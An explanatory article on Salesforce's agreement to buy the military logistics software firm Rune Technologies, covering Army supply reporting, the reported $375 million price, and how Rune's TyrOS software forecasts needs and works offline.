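# Salesforce's acquisition of the defence software company Rune Technologies

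## Rune, Salesforce and the problem of supplying troops without a network

On 29 October 2026 Salesforce, the American business software company, announced that it would buy Rune Technologies, a startup in Arlington, Virginia, for an undisclosed price. Rune makes TyrOS, software that forecasts what military units will need and plans how to deliver it, even where the network is weak or unavailable. According to Reuters' *Salesforce to buy defense tech firm Rune in military business push* (2026), Salesforce is buying Rune to expand Missionforce, its business serving the US military and government agencies.

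### How an army keeps count

Military logistics is the work of supplying a force with fuel, ammunition, food, water and spare parts, moving the force and its supplies by truck, ship and aircraft, and keeping its equipment running. Soldiers also speak of sustainment, which means keeping a force supplied, maintained and able to continue. Even a small part of an army needs large quantities. *The Trouble with LOGSTATs* (Barron, 2025) gives the example of a combined arms battalion, a US Army unit of tanks and armoured infantry, whose vehicles hold more than 24,000 gallons of fuel just after refuelling. Three days of packaged meals for a battalion come to 350 cases, even with cooks providing one meal a day.

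Headquarters cannot see those stocks directly, so commanders learn of them from the logistics status report, or LOGSTAT. Under Army doctrine, it lists what a unit has on hand and what it expects to need over the next 72 hours. *Using LOGSTAT reporting to train as we fight* (Downie, Roosa and colleagues, 2016) describes how squads and platoons report to their company, and companies to their battalion's supply staff, who check the figures and send one report to the brigade. The brigade decides which needs come first and arranges delivery. It asks the division above for anything it cannot supply itself, and Barron wants those requests submitted two to three days ahead so that the division has time to react.

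Most of this work is done by hand. Barron writes that a company on operations is unlikely to have a computer and a connection good enough for a spreadsheet of 60 lines or more. It does better to type a short message on a vehicle terminal, read the numbers over FM radio or, failing that, hand over a sheet of paper. At battalion level, where the staff probably have computers, someone gathers the messages into Excel. The Army also has forecasting tools, including an Excel workbook that runs offline, but Barron recommends that battalions and smaller units work out future needs by hand from the planning figures in a staff manual, because this requires no connection and, with some preparation, no computer.

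Rune's case for TyrOS starts from these habits. In the company's 2025 announcement of a funding round, its chief executive, David Tuttle, spoke of replacing "the whiteboards and spreadsheets" that logisticians use. The two Army articles also describe spreadsheets, along with radio calls and typed messages, but neither mentions whiteboards. It is harder to say how often the method fails. Downie and colleagues, who coached units at the Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana, watched six consecutive exercises and put the brigades' status reporting at under 48 percent, without explaining what the percentage measured. That figure is ten years old, but the complaint is still current. In May 2026 the Army Applications Laboratory (2026), inviting proposals to fix the problem, wrote that "delayed, manual reporting" keeps units from knowing how much fuel, ammunition and water they have at any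 moment, so logistics units can only react.

Small errors in supply reports grow as they pass up the chain of command. In Barron's example, each combined arms battalion in a brigade reports a need for 5,000 gallons of fuel that it has no room for, and the brigade then asks the division for more than 15,000 excess gallons. Four tankers and eight soldiers make an unnecessary trip, and each battalion's own supply convoy takes an extra fuel truck with two more soldiers. A call from the battalion's supply officer to the companies would have caught the error. Short reports also cause waste, because they replace the number with a colour (green, amber, red or black). Units have tended to report red once they fall to 70 percent, and if red triggers an emergency delivery of fuel, a convoy sets off with less than one truckload.

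Barron, who trains supply staff at the National Training Center in California, says units struggle less with how to report than with what to report. They may not know, for example, whether fuel already in the tanks counts as on hand or what "100 percent" of a battalion's ammunition means. Some platoons run out of time to count and send "No change". A forecasting program would rely on these unreliable reports. In *Automating Reporting for Better AI* (2026), Army officers Paddock and Kilbride propose automating the counting entirely. In their scenario, a truck returns from a mission with its fault codes already stored in its sensors, so nobody has to type them in. The truck sends no radio traffic, and camouflage netting at the maintenance bay reduces its radio signature.

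### Why the network fails at the front

Emissions control is deliberate radio silence, which a unit keeps so that an enemy with direction-finding equipment cannot locate it by its signals and target it with artillery. A unit may therefore cut itself off from the network even when all its radios work.

The enemy can cause other failures by jamming, which drowns a radio signal in noise on the same frequency, or by using missiles and cyberattacks to knock out the relay stations, cables and servers that a message passes through. Defense Tech Signals' *Issue #11*, an admiring newsletter profile of Rune, expects both jamming and strict emissions control in a war between major powers. It also cites the 1,700 miles between Guam and Taiwan when discussing shipping times in the Pacific, but distance strains networks as well. Most ground radios do not reach far over the horizon, so a force spread across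 islands depends on satellites and other relays, any of which it could lose.

Reports can go missing without any enemy interference. In training exercises in the United States, the explanations Barron commonly hears include that the unit was moving its command post, that the Army's unclassified network was down, and that the message was sent but never arrived.

Army writers assume that a brigade would be cut off at times in a real war, though nobody knows how much of the time. In *The Data Advantage*, Lieutenant General Mohan (2025) lists contested networks among the reasons supply work must rely more on automation. The U.S. Army's *The Revolution of Army Sustainment* describes cyber operations as a danger to logistics networks that is no longer theoretical, and doctrine as now based on the assumption that sustainment will continue "under persistent attack".

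Much software runs in data centres, where servers hold the records and do the calculations while the user's laptop only displays a page. If the link is cut, the user can neither enter a new count nor run a new forecast. Mercury, an Army planning program that was still in development when Barron wrote, has this problem. It lets staffs build forecasts down to company level and share them as they work, but it is web-based, and Barron notes that the connection it requires is harder to get in smaller units, which are nearest the fighting.

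Rune proposes to do the computing at the edge, on computers that units hold in the field. In Rune Technologies' announcement of an Army research award, Tuttle contrasted this with relying on "distant servers that become unavailable in contested environments". Salesforce's release on the purchase, which Targeted News Service carried, describes Rune as an "edge-native" company. Paper and the Army's Excel workbook also work offline, but Rune promises to keep forecasting while the connection is down and to update with other units' figures when it returns. Until then, the forecasts cannot account for changes in those units' stocks since the link dropped.

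### The buyer

Salesforce, by contrast, built its business on software that customers reach over the internet. Its main product is customer relationship management (CRM) software, which companies use to keep records of customers, sales and requests for help. According to its own history, Salesforce listed on the New York Stock Exchange on 23 June 2004, when it raised $110 million and had 767 employees. Marc Benioff is its chair and chief executive. The company now puts much of its effort into AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as settling a customer's query without a person directing each step, and it has been buying other firms to support that work. Salesforce (2026) announced in June that it would pay about $3.6 billion for Fin, whose agent answers customers by chat, email and phone. Reuters also lists an $8 billion deal for Informatica in 2025 and one of about $5.66 billion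 for Braze, a maker of marketing software, the week before the Rune announcement. It links the acquisitions to investors' worry that AI could erode demand for traditional software. Rune is far smaller than any of these companies, and its customers are soldiers. Buying it fits a separate ambition, which Salesforce made public in September 2025 when it launched Missionforce.

### Rune before the sale

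Rune's founders, Tuttle and Peter Goldsborough, came from Anduril, an American maker of drones, sensors and military software. Dina (2026) writes in *Salesforce to buy military AI startup Rune for a reported $375m* that they started the company in 2024 after holding leadership roles at Anduril. Defense Tech Signals dates the founding to 4 July and reports that Tuttle had been an officer in Joint Special Operations Command, which oversees elite US military units, and that Goldsborough had worked on AI at Facebook. At Anduril, both worked on command and control, the systems through which commanders follow a battle and give orders. When Rune announced its first funding, Tuttle argued that technology companies had invested heavily in command and control, and "now the question becomes how do we sustain the force?" Tuttle later said in *Anduril alums raise $24M Series A* that the consumption of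 munitions and supplies in the Ukraine war would overwhelm any process that relies on people and paper.

Rune raised that first funding, $6.2 million, in February 2025. Andreessen Horowitz, a large Silicon Valley venture capital firm, led the round. Point72 Ventures and XYZ Venture Capital also took part, and several defence technology executives invested personally, including Anduril's senior vice-president of software. Before Rune raised any more money, Defense Tech Signals reported that the company had no revenue yet and no public contracts.

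Five months later, in July 2025, Rune raised $24 million in a Series A round, almost four times as much as in its first round. Human Capital led the Series A, Rune's largest round. Washington Technology's *Rune Technologies fetches $24M in Series A capital* (2025) notes that the firm had earlier backed Anduril. Rune's founders and one of its first backers also had a history with Anduril. Pax VC and Washington Harbour Partners also invested, as did the three venture firms from the first round. By then Rune had pilot deployments with the Army and the Marine Corps. Palantir, a data analysis company and military contractor, had accepted Rune into its fellowship for startups, and Rune had connected TyrOS to Palantir's software.

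The last investor to appear before the sale was IQT, formerly In-Q-Tel, a not-for-profit that invests in technology on behalf of the US national security community. Rune announced the investment on 24 September 2025 without giving an amount (Rune Technologies, 2025). The two earlier rounds add up to $30.2 million. *Salesforce buys Rune Technologies for new defense portfolio* (Metinko, 2026) still puts the total at about $30 million on the day of the sale, so either IQT invested little or the published totals leave its money out.

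### What the contract figures mean

Much of what outsiders know about Rune's business since then comes from Army contracts, whose headline figures are easy to misread. An indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity (IDIQ) contract sets terms and a ceiling, which is the most that the government may order, and leaves the actual purchases to later orders. The government does not promise to spend up to the ceiling. Obligated money is the part that it has legally committed to pay under an order. Rune's IDIQ contract with the Army, from June 2026, had a ceiling of $99 million, which a modification of 2 October raised to $349 million, according to EconoTimes' *Salesforce Agrees to Buy Rune to Extend Its Defense Logistics Business* (2026). The increase allowed the Army to order more but did not by itself pay Rune anything.

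## The agreement and the reported price

Salesforce described the deal as "a definitive agreement" in a release that Targeted News Service carried. It has not published what it will pay for Rune, and EconoTimes reports that it gave no other financial terms. The $375 million price that has circulated since the announcement comes from two unnamed sources.

### What the agreement commits the companies to

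A definitive agreement is the contract of sale. Companies often begin with a letter of intent, which sketches the main terms but leaves both sides largely free to withdraw. The definitive agreement commits the owners to sell and the buyer to pay, at a fixed price or by a fixed formula, provided that certain conditions are met at closing. The seller also vouches for the state of the business, for example that it owns its code and has disclosed any lawsuits. Until the sale closes, the seller normally has to keep running the company as usual and stop looking for other buyers. If one side refuses to complete the sale without a reason the contract allows, the other can sue for damages or ask a court to enforce the deal.

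Salesforce will take ownership of Rune when the deal closes and it pays for the company. Until then, Rune remains a separate company under its own management, and antitrust law limits how much Salesforce can direct its business. Reuters reported that Salesforce expects to close in the fourth quarter of its fiscal year 2027, which runs from 1 November 2026 to 31 January 2027. Salesforce has not given a more exact date, and the timing depends on what EconoTimes calls "customary closing requirements".

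Most such contracts require that the seller's shareholders approve, no court has forbidden the sale, the seller's statements about the business are still accurate, and nothing has badly damaged the business since signing. Regulators may also have to agree. When Salesforce announced the purchase of Fin in June, it listed "required regulatory clearances" among the customary conditions.

Antitrust review is the clearance most likely to matter for the purchase of an American startup. Above a certain deal size, the buyer and seller must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, then wait, normally for 30 days, before closing. A price of $375 million would be high enough, but at that level the requirement also depends on the two companies' sales and assets. Rune's are not public, so it is unclear from the price whether the companies had to file.

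Rune's shares do not trade, so outsiders cannot use a share price to judge roughly how likely investors think the deal is to fail. They can do so for Braze, the listed marketing software company that Salesforce agreed in October to buy for $47.50 a share in cash. Braze closed on the day of that agreement at $45.57, EconoTimes reported, about 4 percent below the offer. Anyone buying at that price would have to wait for the money and accept the risk that the approvals would not come.

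The purchase was probably still pending on 2 December 2026, when Salesforce reported its quarterly results. *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* (Wheatley, 2026) lists Fin as a completed purchase and Braze and the customer service software firm Cresta as announced ones, but does not list Rune. The omission is weak evidence, since a journalist could easily leave out so small a deal, but Salesforce also had two months left in the period in which it expected to complete the purchase.

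Salesforce has recorded the closing of smaller purchases in an editor's note at the top of the original announcement. It used these notes to report that it completed its purchase of Qualified, which makes AI marketing agents, on 1 April 2026 and of Apromore, whose software analyses business processes, on 3 November 2025. A similar note on the Rune announcement would be the simplest sign that the sale had gone through.

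### Where the $375 million comes from

Margaux MacColl reported the price for Resilience Media, a news outlet that covers defence technology. Dina relayed the report in The Next Web on 1 November, writing that MacColl cited two sources familiar with the matter and that Salesforce is paying in cash and shares. The Next Web had not verified the figure.

Having two sources makes the reported price of $375 million more credible, and the figure is precise enough to suggest that they knew the terms. However, both may have relied on the same document or adviser, and people close to a sale sometimes have an interest in a high number. A headline price can also include money that depends on later events, such as payments to founders who stay for several years. Nothing reported so far indicates whether this one does.

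Paying partly in shares makes the price somewhat uncertain. Dina does not give the split between cash and shares, and Salesforce's stock fell more than 10 percent in after-hours trading on 2 December. If the agreement fixes the number of shares Rune's owners will receive, a fall in the stock reduces their payment. If it fixes the value of the shares, Salesforce has to hand over more of them. The reported $375 million is therefore best read as the value of the deal at about the time of signing.

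A company listed in the United States must tell its shareholders about purchases that matter to the business as a whole. Rune is small by that measure, so Salesforce's silence about the price is not suspicious in itself. Wheatley gives Salesforce's revenue for the quarter to 31 October as $11.63 billion, which makes $375 million equal to about three days of sales. Salesforce did publish a price for Fin, but that purchase was almost ten times as large. The figure for Rune could still appear in the annual report for the year to 31 January 2027, although companies may combine several small purchases into one sum.

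### What the ratios measure

Resilience Media also reported, citing one source, that investors valued the whole of Rune at $134 million when they last bought a stake in it. At $375 million, Salesforce would be paying about 2.8 times that valuation, though this ratio is no more reliable than the single source for the lower figure.

Investors most likely set that valuation in the Series A round of July 2025, when Rune raised $24 million. If the $134 million includes that money, the new investors bought about 18 percent of the company, a typical share for a Series A, which makes the figure plausible. If it excludes the money, Rune was worth $158 million after the round, and the multiple drops to 2.4.

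The 180 percent rise over Rune's last valuation is hard to compare with the premium Salesforce offered for Braze. Braze's shares rose 51.7 percent on the day of the announcement, which implies that they had closed at about $30 the day before, and Salesforce's offer was some 58 percent above that close. Rune's valuation, by contrast, was probably 15 months old and came before its main Army contract. Part of the 180 percent rise reflects what Rune achieved in those months, and the rest is the premium Salesforce paid. The published figures are not enough to separate the two.

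The other ratio compares the price with the money Rune had raised, about $30 million according to Metinko, and comes to 12.5. The investors' overall return would be lower than this because they own only part of Rune, and the founders and employees own much of the rest. If the Series A investors did pay $24 million for 18 percent, their stake would be worth about $67 million at the reported price, or 2.8 times what they paid, before allowing for any shares Rune issued afterwards. The February 2025 investors probably did better, because startups usually sell their first shares at lower prices, but the valuation in that round is not public.

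Neither ratio compares the price with Rune's sales. Buyers of software companies usually make that comparison with a revenue multiple, the price divided by a year's revenue, which lets them compare companies of different sizes. For example, Salesforce paid $8 billion for Informatica, a data management company. According to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026), Informatica contributed $470 million to Salesforce's revenue in the latest quarter. At that rate it brings in $1.88 billion a year, so the price was a little over four times Informatica's current annual revenue.

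At the same multiple, a price of $375 million would imply that Rune has annual revenue of about $88 million. That is unlikely, since Rune had no revenue in the first half of 2025, according to Defense Tech Signals. Salesforce is more likely paying for the sales it expects Rune to make later, along with the product and the people who built it.

Rune's revenue does not appear to have been published, and its government contracts are a poor guide to it. The five-year Army contract has a ceiling of $349 million, or roughly $70 million a year, but Rune would receive that much only if the Army ordered everything the contract allows. EconoTimes reports that Rune also belongs to a group of software vendors whose contracts under another Army programme had a combined initial one-year value of about $93.6 million, but the Army did not state Rune's share.

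### Salesforce's larger purchases

Rune is by far the smallest of the five acquisitions below. The prices for Cresta and Rune come from press reports.

| Company | Product | Price | Agreed | Position on 2 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informatica | Data management software | $8 billion | 2025 | Completed |
| Braze | Marketing software | About $5.66 billion | October 2026 | Announced |
| Fin | AI agent for customer service | About $3.6 billion | June 2026 | Completed |
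| Cresta | Customer service automation | $2.7 billion (reported) | November 2026 | Announced |
| Rune | Military logistics software | $375 million (reported) | October 2026 | Announced |

The other four total almost $20 billion, and Rune's reported price is less than 2 percent of that. They also have much more in common with one another than with Rune. Braze, Fin and Cresta all make software for dealing with customers, Salesforce's original business, and Informatica's products organise the data that such software uses. Salesforce can offer all of these products to its existing customers, few of which have any use for Rune's program for planning ammunition deliveries.

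### Investors' worry about AI

Salesforce has a lot to lose if AI erodes demand for traditional software, as investors fear. Subscriptions and support brought in $11.1 billion last quarter, about 95 percent of its revenue, and businesses commonly pay for such software by the "seat", a licence for each employee who uses it. If an AI agent takes over the work of ten sales assistants, the customer may need ten fewer seats. The remaining staff may also have less reason to open Salesforce's own screens if another company's AI assistant can fetch the records for them.

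Benioff, the chief executive, rejects this argument. CRN Asia's *Salesforce Q3 earnings* quotes him telling analysts in December 2025 that there was "a false narrative that somehow the core is in jeopardy" from large language models. A year later, Wheatley reports, he called the seats customers buy "durable" and said customers were signing longer contracts. Longer contracts protect revenue for a time, but they also delay a customer's decision about how many seats it still needs.

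Salesforce also points to how much customers use its own AI products. EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026) reports the company's count of 7.2 billion tasks handled by its agents and AI features in the quarter, compared with 4 billion in an earlier period on a restated measure. Salesforce defines what counts as a task, and the total does not show what customers paid. According to earlier company figures, its AI agent platform, Agentforce, and its data platform, Data 360, together had nearly $3.9 billion in annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of current subscriptions. That is roughly 9 percent of what Salesforce now earns from subscriptions and support in a year.

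Salesforce has also responded by letting outside AI systems into its software. In August, it announced a partnership with the AI company Anthropic called Claudeforce (Salesforce, 2026). The partnership began with a plugin of 37 ready-made sales skills, which lets salespeople look up current deals and update records from Claude, Anthropic's assistant, without opening Salesforce. On 2 December, Salesforce introduced a similar plugin for OpenAI's ChatGPT. Desiree Motamedi, Salesforce's chief product marketing officer, told reporters that the permissions and controls a company has already set up "carry through" to the assistant.

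The reasoning is that customers will still need a trusted place to keep their records and the rules about who may change them, whichever assistant their staff prefer. That may well be true, but accepting that staff may prefer other assistants means accepting part of the investors' case. An employee who works mainly in Claude or ChatGPT deals with Salesforce only indirectly, so charging for each person who logs in makes less sense. Salesforce may have to find another way to charge for access to its data.

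Acquisitions add revenue, which makes it harder to tell how well a company's existing business is doing. In August, Salesforce raised its revenue forecast for the year by $200 million. It expected to gain $200 million from two pending purchases, Fin and Contentful, and $100 million from growth in its existing business, but to lose $100 million to exchange rates. In the same forecast, Informatica accounted for slightly more than 3 percentage points of the 12 percent growth that Salesforce expected in subscription and support revenue.

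Salesforce's shares fell in December because the company forecast revenue of $12.14 billion to $12.29 billion for the following quarter, when analysts had expected $12.34 billion. They fell even though revenue for the latest quarter rose 13 percent and adjusted earnings were well above analysts' estimates. Free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, was $1.47 billion, below the expected $1.94 billion. The weak forecast is consistent with the pessimists' predictions of slowing growth, but it does not prove that AI is taking customers away. Salesforce said exchange rates would reduce revenue by about $50 million.

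Rune is too small to make much difference to Salesforce's revenue. Even if it earned $100 million a year, probably far more than it does now, it would add only about 0.2 percent to the $46 billion that Salesforce expects in annual revenue. Rune's software may be less exposed to competition from AI assistants than Salesforce's main products, because a military unit that has lost its network cannot use an assistant that runs in a distant data centre. Salesforce's own claim for the deal is limited to national security. Kendall Collins, the chief executive of Missionforce, called it "our most significant acquisition in this space".

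## How TyrOS forecasts, plans and works offline

TyrOS collects figures on a force's supplies and transport, estimates what each unit will need, proposes how to deliver it and leaves the decision to a person. Nearly all public descriptions of these steps come from Rune or from Army papers on what the service wants to buy. The Army's notice of the June contract, in HigherGov's *Rune Technologies Inc. Enterprise Contract* (2026), mentions "predictive analytics, and automated decision support" but gives no detail. Where Rune has not explained a step, the general methods of logistics software show how it could work, though TyrOS may do it differently.

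The fullest Army account is a call for proposals from the Army Applications Laboratory under a research programme named PORTAL. The laboratory wanted software for brigades and smaller units that would track supplies, predict consumption and recommend resupply plans, even on poor networks. Rune Technologies announced a $2 million award under the programme in March 2026. It lists the same functions, in much the same words, as core capabilities of TyrOS. The announcement describes what TyrOS "will provide" during 18 months of work with troops, so the list partly describes planned capabilities.

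### The figures it takes in

According to Rune, as reported in Military Aerospace's *Army awards $99 million contract for AI-enabled TyrOS logistics platform*, TyrOS combines supply, transport, maintenance, personnel and operational data with maps. Logisticians then work from a common operating picture, a shared display of what the force has and where.

Other Army systems already hold much of this information. The laboratory asked for software that could read data from the Joint Battle Command-Platform, the map and messaging terminal in Army vehicles; the Global Combat Support System-Army (GCSS-Army), which holds supply and maintenance records; and the Army's personnel and pay system. In its March announcement, Rune committed to integrating TyrOS with the vehicle terminal and GCSS-Army but did not mention the personnel system.

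The quality of these records varies a good deal. In *Army Sustainment Enterprise's Delayed Approach to Data Modernization*, Platz and Smith (2025) write that GCSS-Army records maintenance and supply in the same way across the Army, down to the individual part, and that units have used the data to predict how much of their equipment will be fit for use. Fuel, water and ammunition have no such central database. The two officers served in the same Stryker brigade, which they say collected fuel and water data differently from an airborne brigade. They point out that a program can convert two formats into one, but this works only if the units collected the data. Conversion also can't show whether a total includes the fuel in vehicles' tanks, which Barron says is one of the things units are unsure about.

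Rune has begun to make hardware that does some of the counting. Rune Technologies' *Rune Launches TyrSense to Track Personnel and Supplies Offline* describes small, rugged tags that use NFC, the short-range radio in contactless bank cards. A soldier scans the tag on a pallet at each handover, and TyrOS records the location of the scanning point, so the tag doesn't need GPS, which an enemy could jam. The recorded location doesn't change between scans, so a pallet on a truck that never arrives will still appear at the last checkpoint. The tags also cannot measure how much fuel is left in a tank. Rune says that sensors for fuel, water and other bulk supplies are still in development, so for now those figures have to come from people or other systems.

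Rune's Autonomy Development Kit is a set of software tools that manufacturers can use to connect their uncrewed vehicles to TyrOS, according to Military Aerospace. A connected vehicle automatically reports its position, fuel, battery condition, faults and carrying capacity. TyrOS can then include it in the same schedule as trucks with drivers.

### From consumption to a forecast

According to Rune Technologies' website, TyrOS bases its forecasts on a unit's past consumption, mission parameters and doctrinal standards. Mission parameters would include how far the unit will drive and whether it expects to attack or defend. Doctrinal standards are planning figures from Army manuals, such as how much fuel a type of vehicle burns in an hour. They are useful mainly when a unit has little history of its own.

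Rune has not explained how it weighs the three. A common method is to start with the manual's figure and move towards the unit's own record as data accumulates. If the manual implies 15,000 litres a day and a battalion has averaged 12,000 over its first few days, a program using this method might forecast 13,500, then move closer to 12,000 if the pattern holds. Rune says it uses machine learning, meaning the program finds patterns in past examples instead of following a formula someone wrote. The term covers everything from a simple statistical fit to a large neural network, and Rune's public descriptions do not specify the type of model, the data it learned from or how accurate its forecasts have been.

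A unit can use a forecast to decide when to order more supplies. This example uses invented figures and a textbook method, which may not be Rune's. A battalion holds 60,000 litres of fuel and uses an average of 12,000 a day, so its stock lasts about five days. Daily use has a standard deviation of 3,000 litres, so on about two days in three the battalion burns between 9,000 and 15,000 litres. A delivery arrives two days after the battalion orders it.

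In those two days, the battalion will use 24,000 litres on average. If it reordered with exactly 24,000 left, it would run out before the trucks came about half the time, so it adds a safety margin. For a bell-shaped distribution, 95 percent of outcomes fall below the average plus 1.645 standard deviations. Over two days the standard deviation is 3,000 × √2 litres, not 3,000 × 2, because heavy and light days partly cancel out. The margin is 1.645 × 3,000 × √2, or about 7,000 litres, so the battalion should reorder when it has 31,000 left. At the average rate, it reaches that level after about two and a half days and has about 7,000 litres left when the trucks arrive. It still has a 5 percent risk of running out before each delivery.

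The calculation assumes that the average stays the same, that each day's use is independent of the previous day's, that the trucks always take exactly two days and that someone has just counted the fuel correctly. Changing one assumption at a time moves the reorder point as follows.

| Assumption changed | Reorder point, litres |
|---|---|
| None | 31,000 |
| Two heavy days always come together | 34,000 |
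| Delivery takes two days on average, with a standard deviation of half a day | 36,000 |
| The latest count is one day old | 44,500 |
| The battalion attacks and uses 20,000 litres a day | 47,000 |

Unreliable delivery matters more here than unpredictable consumption. A half-day delay leaves the battalion needing another 6,000 litres, while consumption over two days normally varies by only about 4,200. An enemy can therefore make the calculation wrong by attacking the supply road, without attacking the battalion itself.

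A sudden change in the fighting does the most damage. Suppose the battalion orders more fuel when it has 31,000 litres left, as the original rule advises, and then goes on the attack, burning 20,000 litres a day. It runs out after 37 hours, with the trucks still 11 hours away. Under the original assumptions, the chance of using 40,000 litres in two days was about one in 12,000, but that figure is no use here because the assumptions described a battalion that was not attacking.

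A forecast based on recent data adjusts slowly. A program that averages the past seven days would raise its estimate from 12,000 litres to only about 13,100 after the first day of the attack. The estimate would be much better if a planner had entered the attack beforehand, which is why mission parameters are useful. But a planner can't do that when the enemy attacks first without warning.

### Sharing out fuel, trucks and roads

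When several units need supplies, someone has to decide which units get them and which vehicles carry them. Rune says TyrOS evaluates the available stock and transport, and Military Aerospace reports that its scheduling software accounts for the mission, the available vehicles and their state of repair, and conditions on the ground. Rune has not published details of how TyrOS makes these calculations.

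Software of this kind commonly treats the problem as optimisation. It searches the possible deliveries for the one that best meets a stated goal, such as the smallest total shortage, without exceeding the stock or the trucks' capacity. Suppose two battalions will each be 20,000 litres short tomorrow, and there are three tankers that carry 10,000 litres each. The total shortage will be 10,000 litres whichever battalion gets the third tanker, so minimising it doesn't determine where that tanker should go. That depends on which battalion the commander thinks matters more, and somebody has to enter that preference into the program as a number or a rule.

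Rune says TyrOS will also recommend resupply routes, which involves a similar judgement. A typical route planner gives each stretch of road a penalty and looks for the route with the lowest total, and a military one can include danger in the penalty. For example, suppose one road takes two hours with a 10 percent chance of attack, and another takes three hours with a 2 percent chance. The longer road is better if losing the convoy would be worse than 12.5 extra hours of driving. The harder part is estimating the chances of attack. The enemy may also learn where to wait if the program keeps recommending the same road.

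### Comparing plans and deciding

The Army calls a possible plan a course of action, and staffs normally prepare more than one. Rune says TyrOS generates these but doesn't explain how it ranks them. Rune takes part in Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), the Army's programme to replace the software and networks its commanders use, so accounts of NGC2 offer some indication. Briefly's *New US Army software predicts ammo and fuel needs*, which summarises a news report, describes planners testing operational plans against simulated enemy actions to see how the demand for ammunition, fuel, repairs or medical help would change. The article describes NGC2 as a whole, so this testing may involve other companies' software.

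In the fuel illustration, such a comparison would show the commander a choice that a single recommended plan would hide. If the battalion orders when it has 31,000 litres left, its risk of running dry is 5 percent in quiet conditions and 98 percent if an attack begins as the order goes out. If it orders at 47,000 litres, the risk is close to zero in quiet conditions and 5 percent in an attack. If planners put the chance of an attack at one in four, the overall risks are about 28 percent and 1 percent. However, ordering earlier means the trucks set out about 32 hours sooner, when another unit may need them more. If no attack comes, they may also arrive with more fuel than the battalion has room for, which is the waste that Barron described.

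Rune has also built an AI agent called Saga on top of TyrOS. In June 2026 the company said Saga "condenses days of logistics planning into seconds", without naming the underlying model or publishing a test to support the claim. It is unclear whether Saga can do all its work offline, since the largest AI models need far more computing power than a laptop has.

The Army's laboratory asked for "suggested" courses of action, which leaves the decision with a commander or a supply officer. A convoy with drivers needs that person's order before it leaves, but uncrewed vehicles could remove that step. Military Aerospace reports that they can receive their tasks through Rune's software, and Rune's public descriptions do not make clear whether a person must approve each one. A profile of the company from the defence conference organiser IDGA describes an "explainable" decision layer, which would help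 the person giving approval. "Explainable" could mean that the software lists the figures behind a recommendation or that it shows how much each figure changed the result, which would be much more useful to a supply officer.

### Working without a connection

*Rune Technologies Peter Goldsborough on modernizing military logistics* (TBPN Digest, 2025) summarises an interview in which Goldsborough, Rune's technology chief, said that TyrOS has to run on a laptop in a jungle or a trench, without reliable internet. Programmers write software differently for those conditions than for a data centre with ample bandwidth. Rune has not published what processor, memory or battery life TyrOS needs, so it is hard to judge how much forecasting a field laptop can do.

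TyrOS can work offline only if the records are on the laptop before the connection fails. Rune says the software keeps inventory, route and vehicle details available offline and sends data when a connection returns, according to EconoTimes. Until then, a supply officer plans with the last figures received from other units.

Rune Technologies describes the design as "offline first" and built around a mesh network, in which each radio or computer can pass on messages for its neighbours. Losing one relay therefore doesn't necessarily cut off everyone behind it. The Defense Post's *Rune Joins Anduril's Next-Gen C2 Prototype Program for the US Army* adds that TyrOS looks for short windows of connectivity, sends the most important information first and uses little bandwidth. It moves processing and storage to the cloud only when it has a link. Somebody also has to decide in advance which data is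 most important. A fuel shortage should presumably go before a routine roll call.

Splitting work this way is also common outside the military. INFORMS (2025), a professional society for operations research, describes hybrid systems that filter and summarise data locally to save bandwidth and keep running through network failures. It says local processing also improves security and privacy. In the field, however, an enemy who captures a laptop may also capture the supply records and routes stored on it. Encryption reduces this risk if the laptop is locked when captured.

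Combining the records when the connection returns is harder, because two copies may have changed separately. For example, two supply teams drawing on the battalion's 60,000 litres might lose contact with each other. One records a withdrawal of 8,000 litres, so its laptop shows 52,000. The other records a withdrawal of 5,000, so its laptop shows 55,000. If the software keeps only the most recently saved total, it will lose one of the withdrawals. It can reach the correct figure of 47,000 by keeping a list of withdrawals and subtracting both from the original stock.

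The error would carry over into the forecast. With 55,000 litres on the screen, the battalion would expect to reach its reorder point in 48 hours but would reach it in 32. By the time it ordered, it would have 23,000 litres instead of 31,000. The risk of running dry before the trucks arrived would rise from 5 percent to about 59 percent.

The software can replay withdrawals in any order, since subtracting 8,000 and then 5,000 from 60,000 gives the same result as subtracting 5,000 first. Each entry needs a unique label so that the software does not subtract it twice if the message arrives by two paths. The method also uses almost no extra bandwidth, because "8,000 withdrawn since last contact" is about as short a message as "52,000 left".

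A fresh count of the fuel is harder to reconcile. If a soldier measures the tank and enters 46,000 litres, the software must determine which withdrawals came before the measurement and which came after, and it may get the order wrong if the laptops' clocks disagree. Promises are harder still. If each team believes it has the full 60,000 litres and promises 35,000 to a different company, together they have promised 10,000 litres that do not exist. One remedy is to give each team a share of the stock in advance, say 30,000 litres, and let it promise no more than that while out of contact. This prevents the double promise, but one team may have to refuse fuel while the other has plenty. If both teams assign the same truck, the software cannot settle the conflict by arithmetic, so a person has to choose which team gets it.

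Rune has not said which of these methods TyrOS uses. Within NGC2, other companies may handle part of the reconciliation. Tom Keane, a senior vice-president at Anduril, which leads one of the programme's teams, said in Rune's announcement that TyrOS had connected to important data sources through Anduril's Lattice Mesh "within hours" and could share data between vehicles and command posts. In June 2026, the Army made Anduril responsible for a common data layer across NGC2, with Palantir as its partner, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). Connecting quickly to that layer is useful, but it does not by itself reconcile two sets of records after a day apart.

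Forecasting could also reduce the need to transmit. Solis (2026), in *Predictive Logistics as a Strategic Imperative for Operational Advantage*, argues that a unit takes on risk when it requests resupply, because the request reveals its intentions and exposes its communications. A headquarters that can predict the need can send fuel to a unit that is keeping radio silence. However, the prediction becomes less certain with each silent day. After four days without a report, the headquarters would expect the illustrative battalion to have 12,000 litres left, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 24,000.

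### Old counts and false ones

Platz and Smith describe headquarters that receive supply reports by email and work from figures one or two days old. In the fuel illustration, a battalion that reported 31,000 litres yesterday probably has 19,000 today, which is not enough to last until a new delivery arrives. If the program has the date of the count, it can subtract a day's expected use and widen the safety margin, which is why the reorder point in the table rises to 44,500. If a clerk enters yesterday's figure as today's, the program will not make these adjustments.

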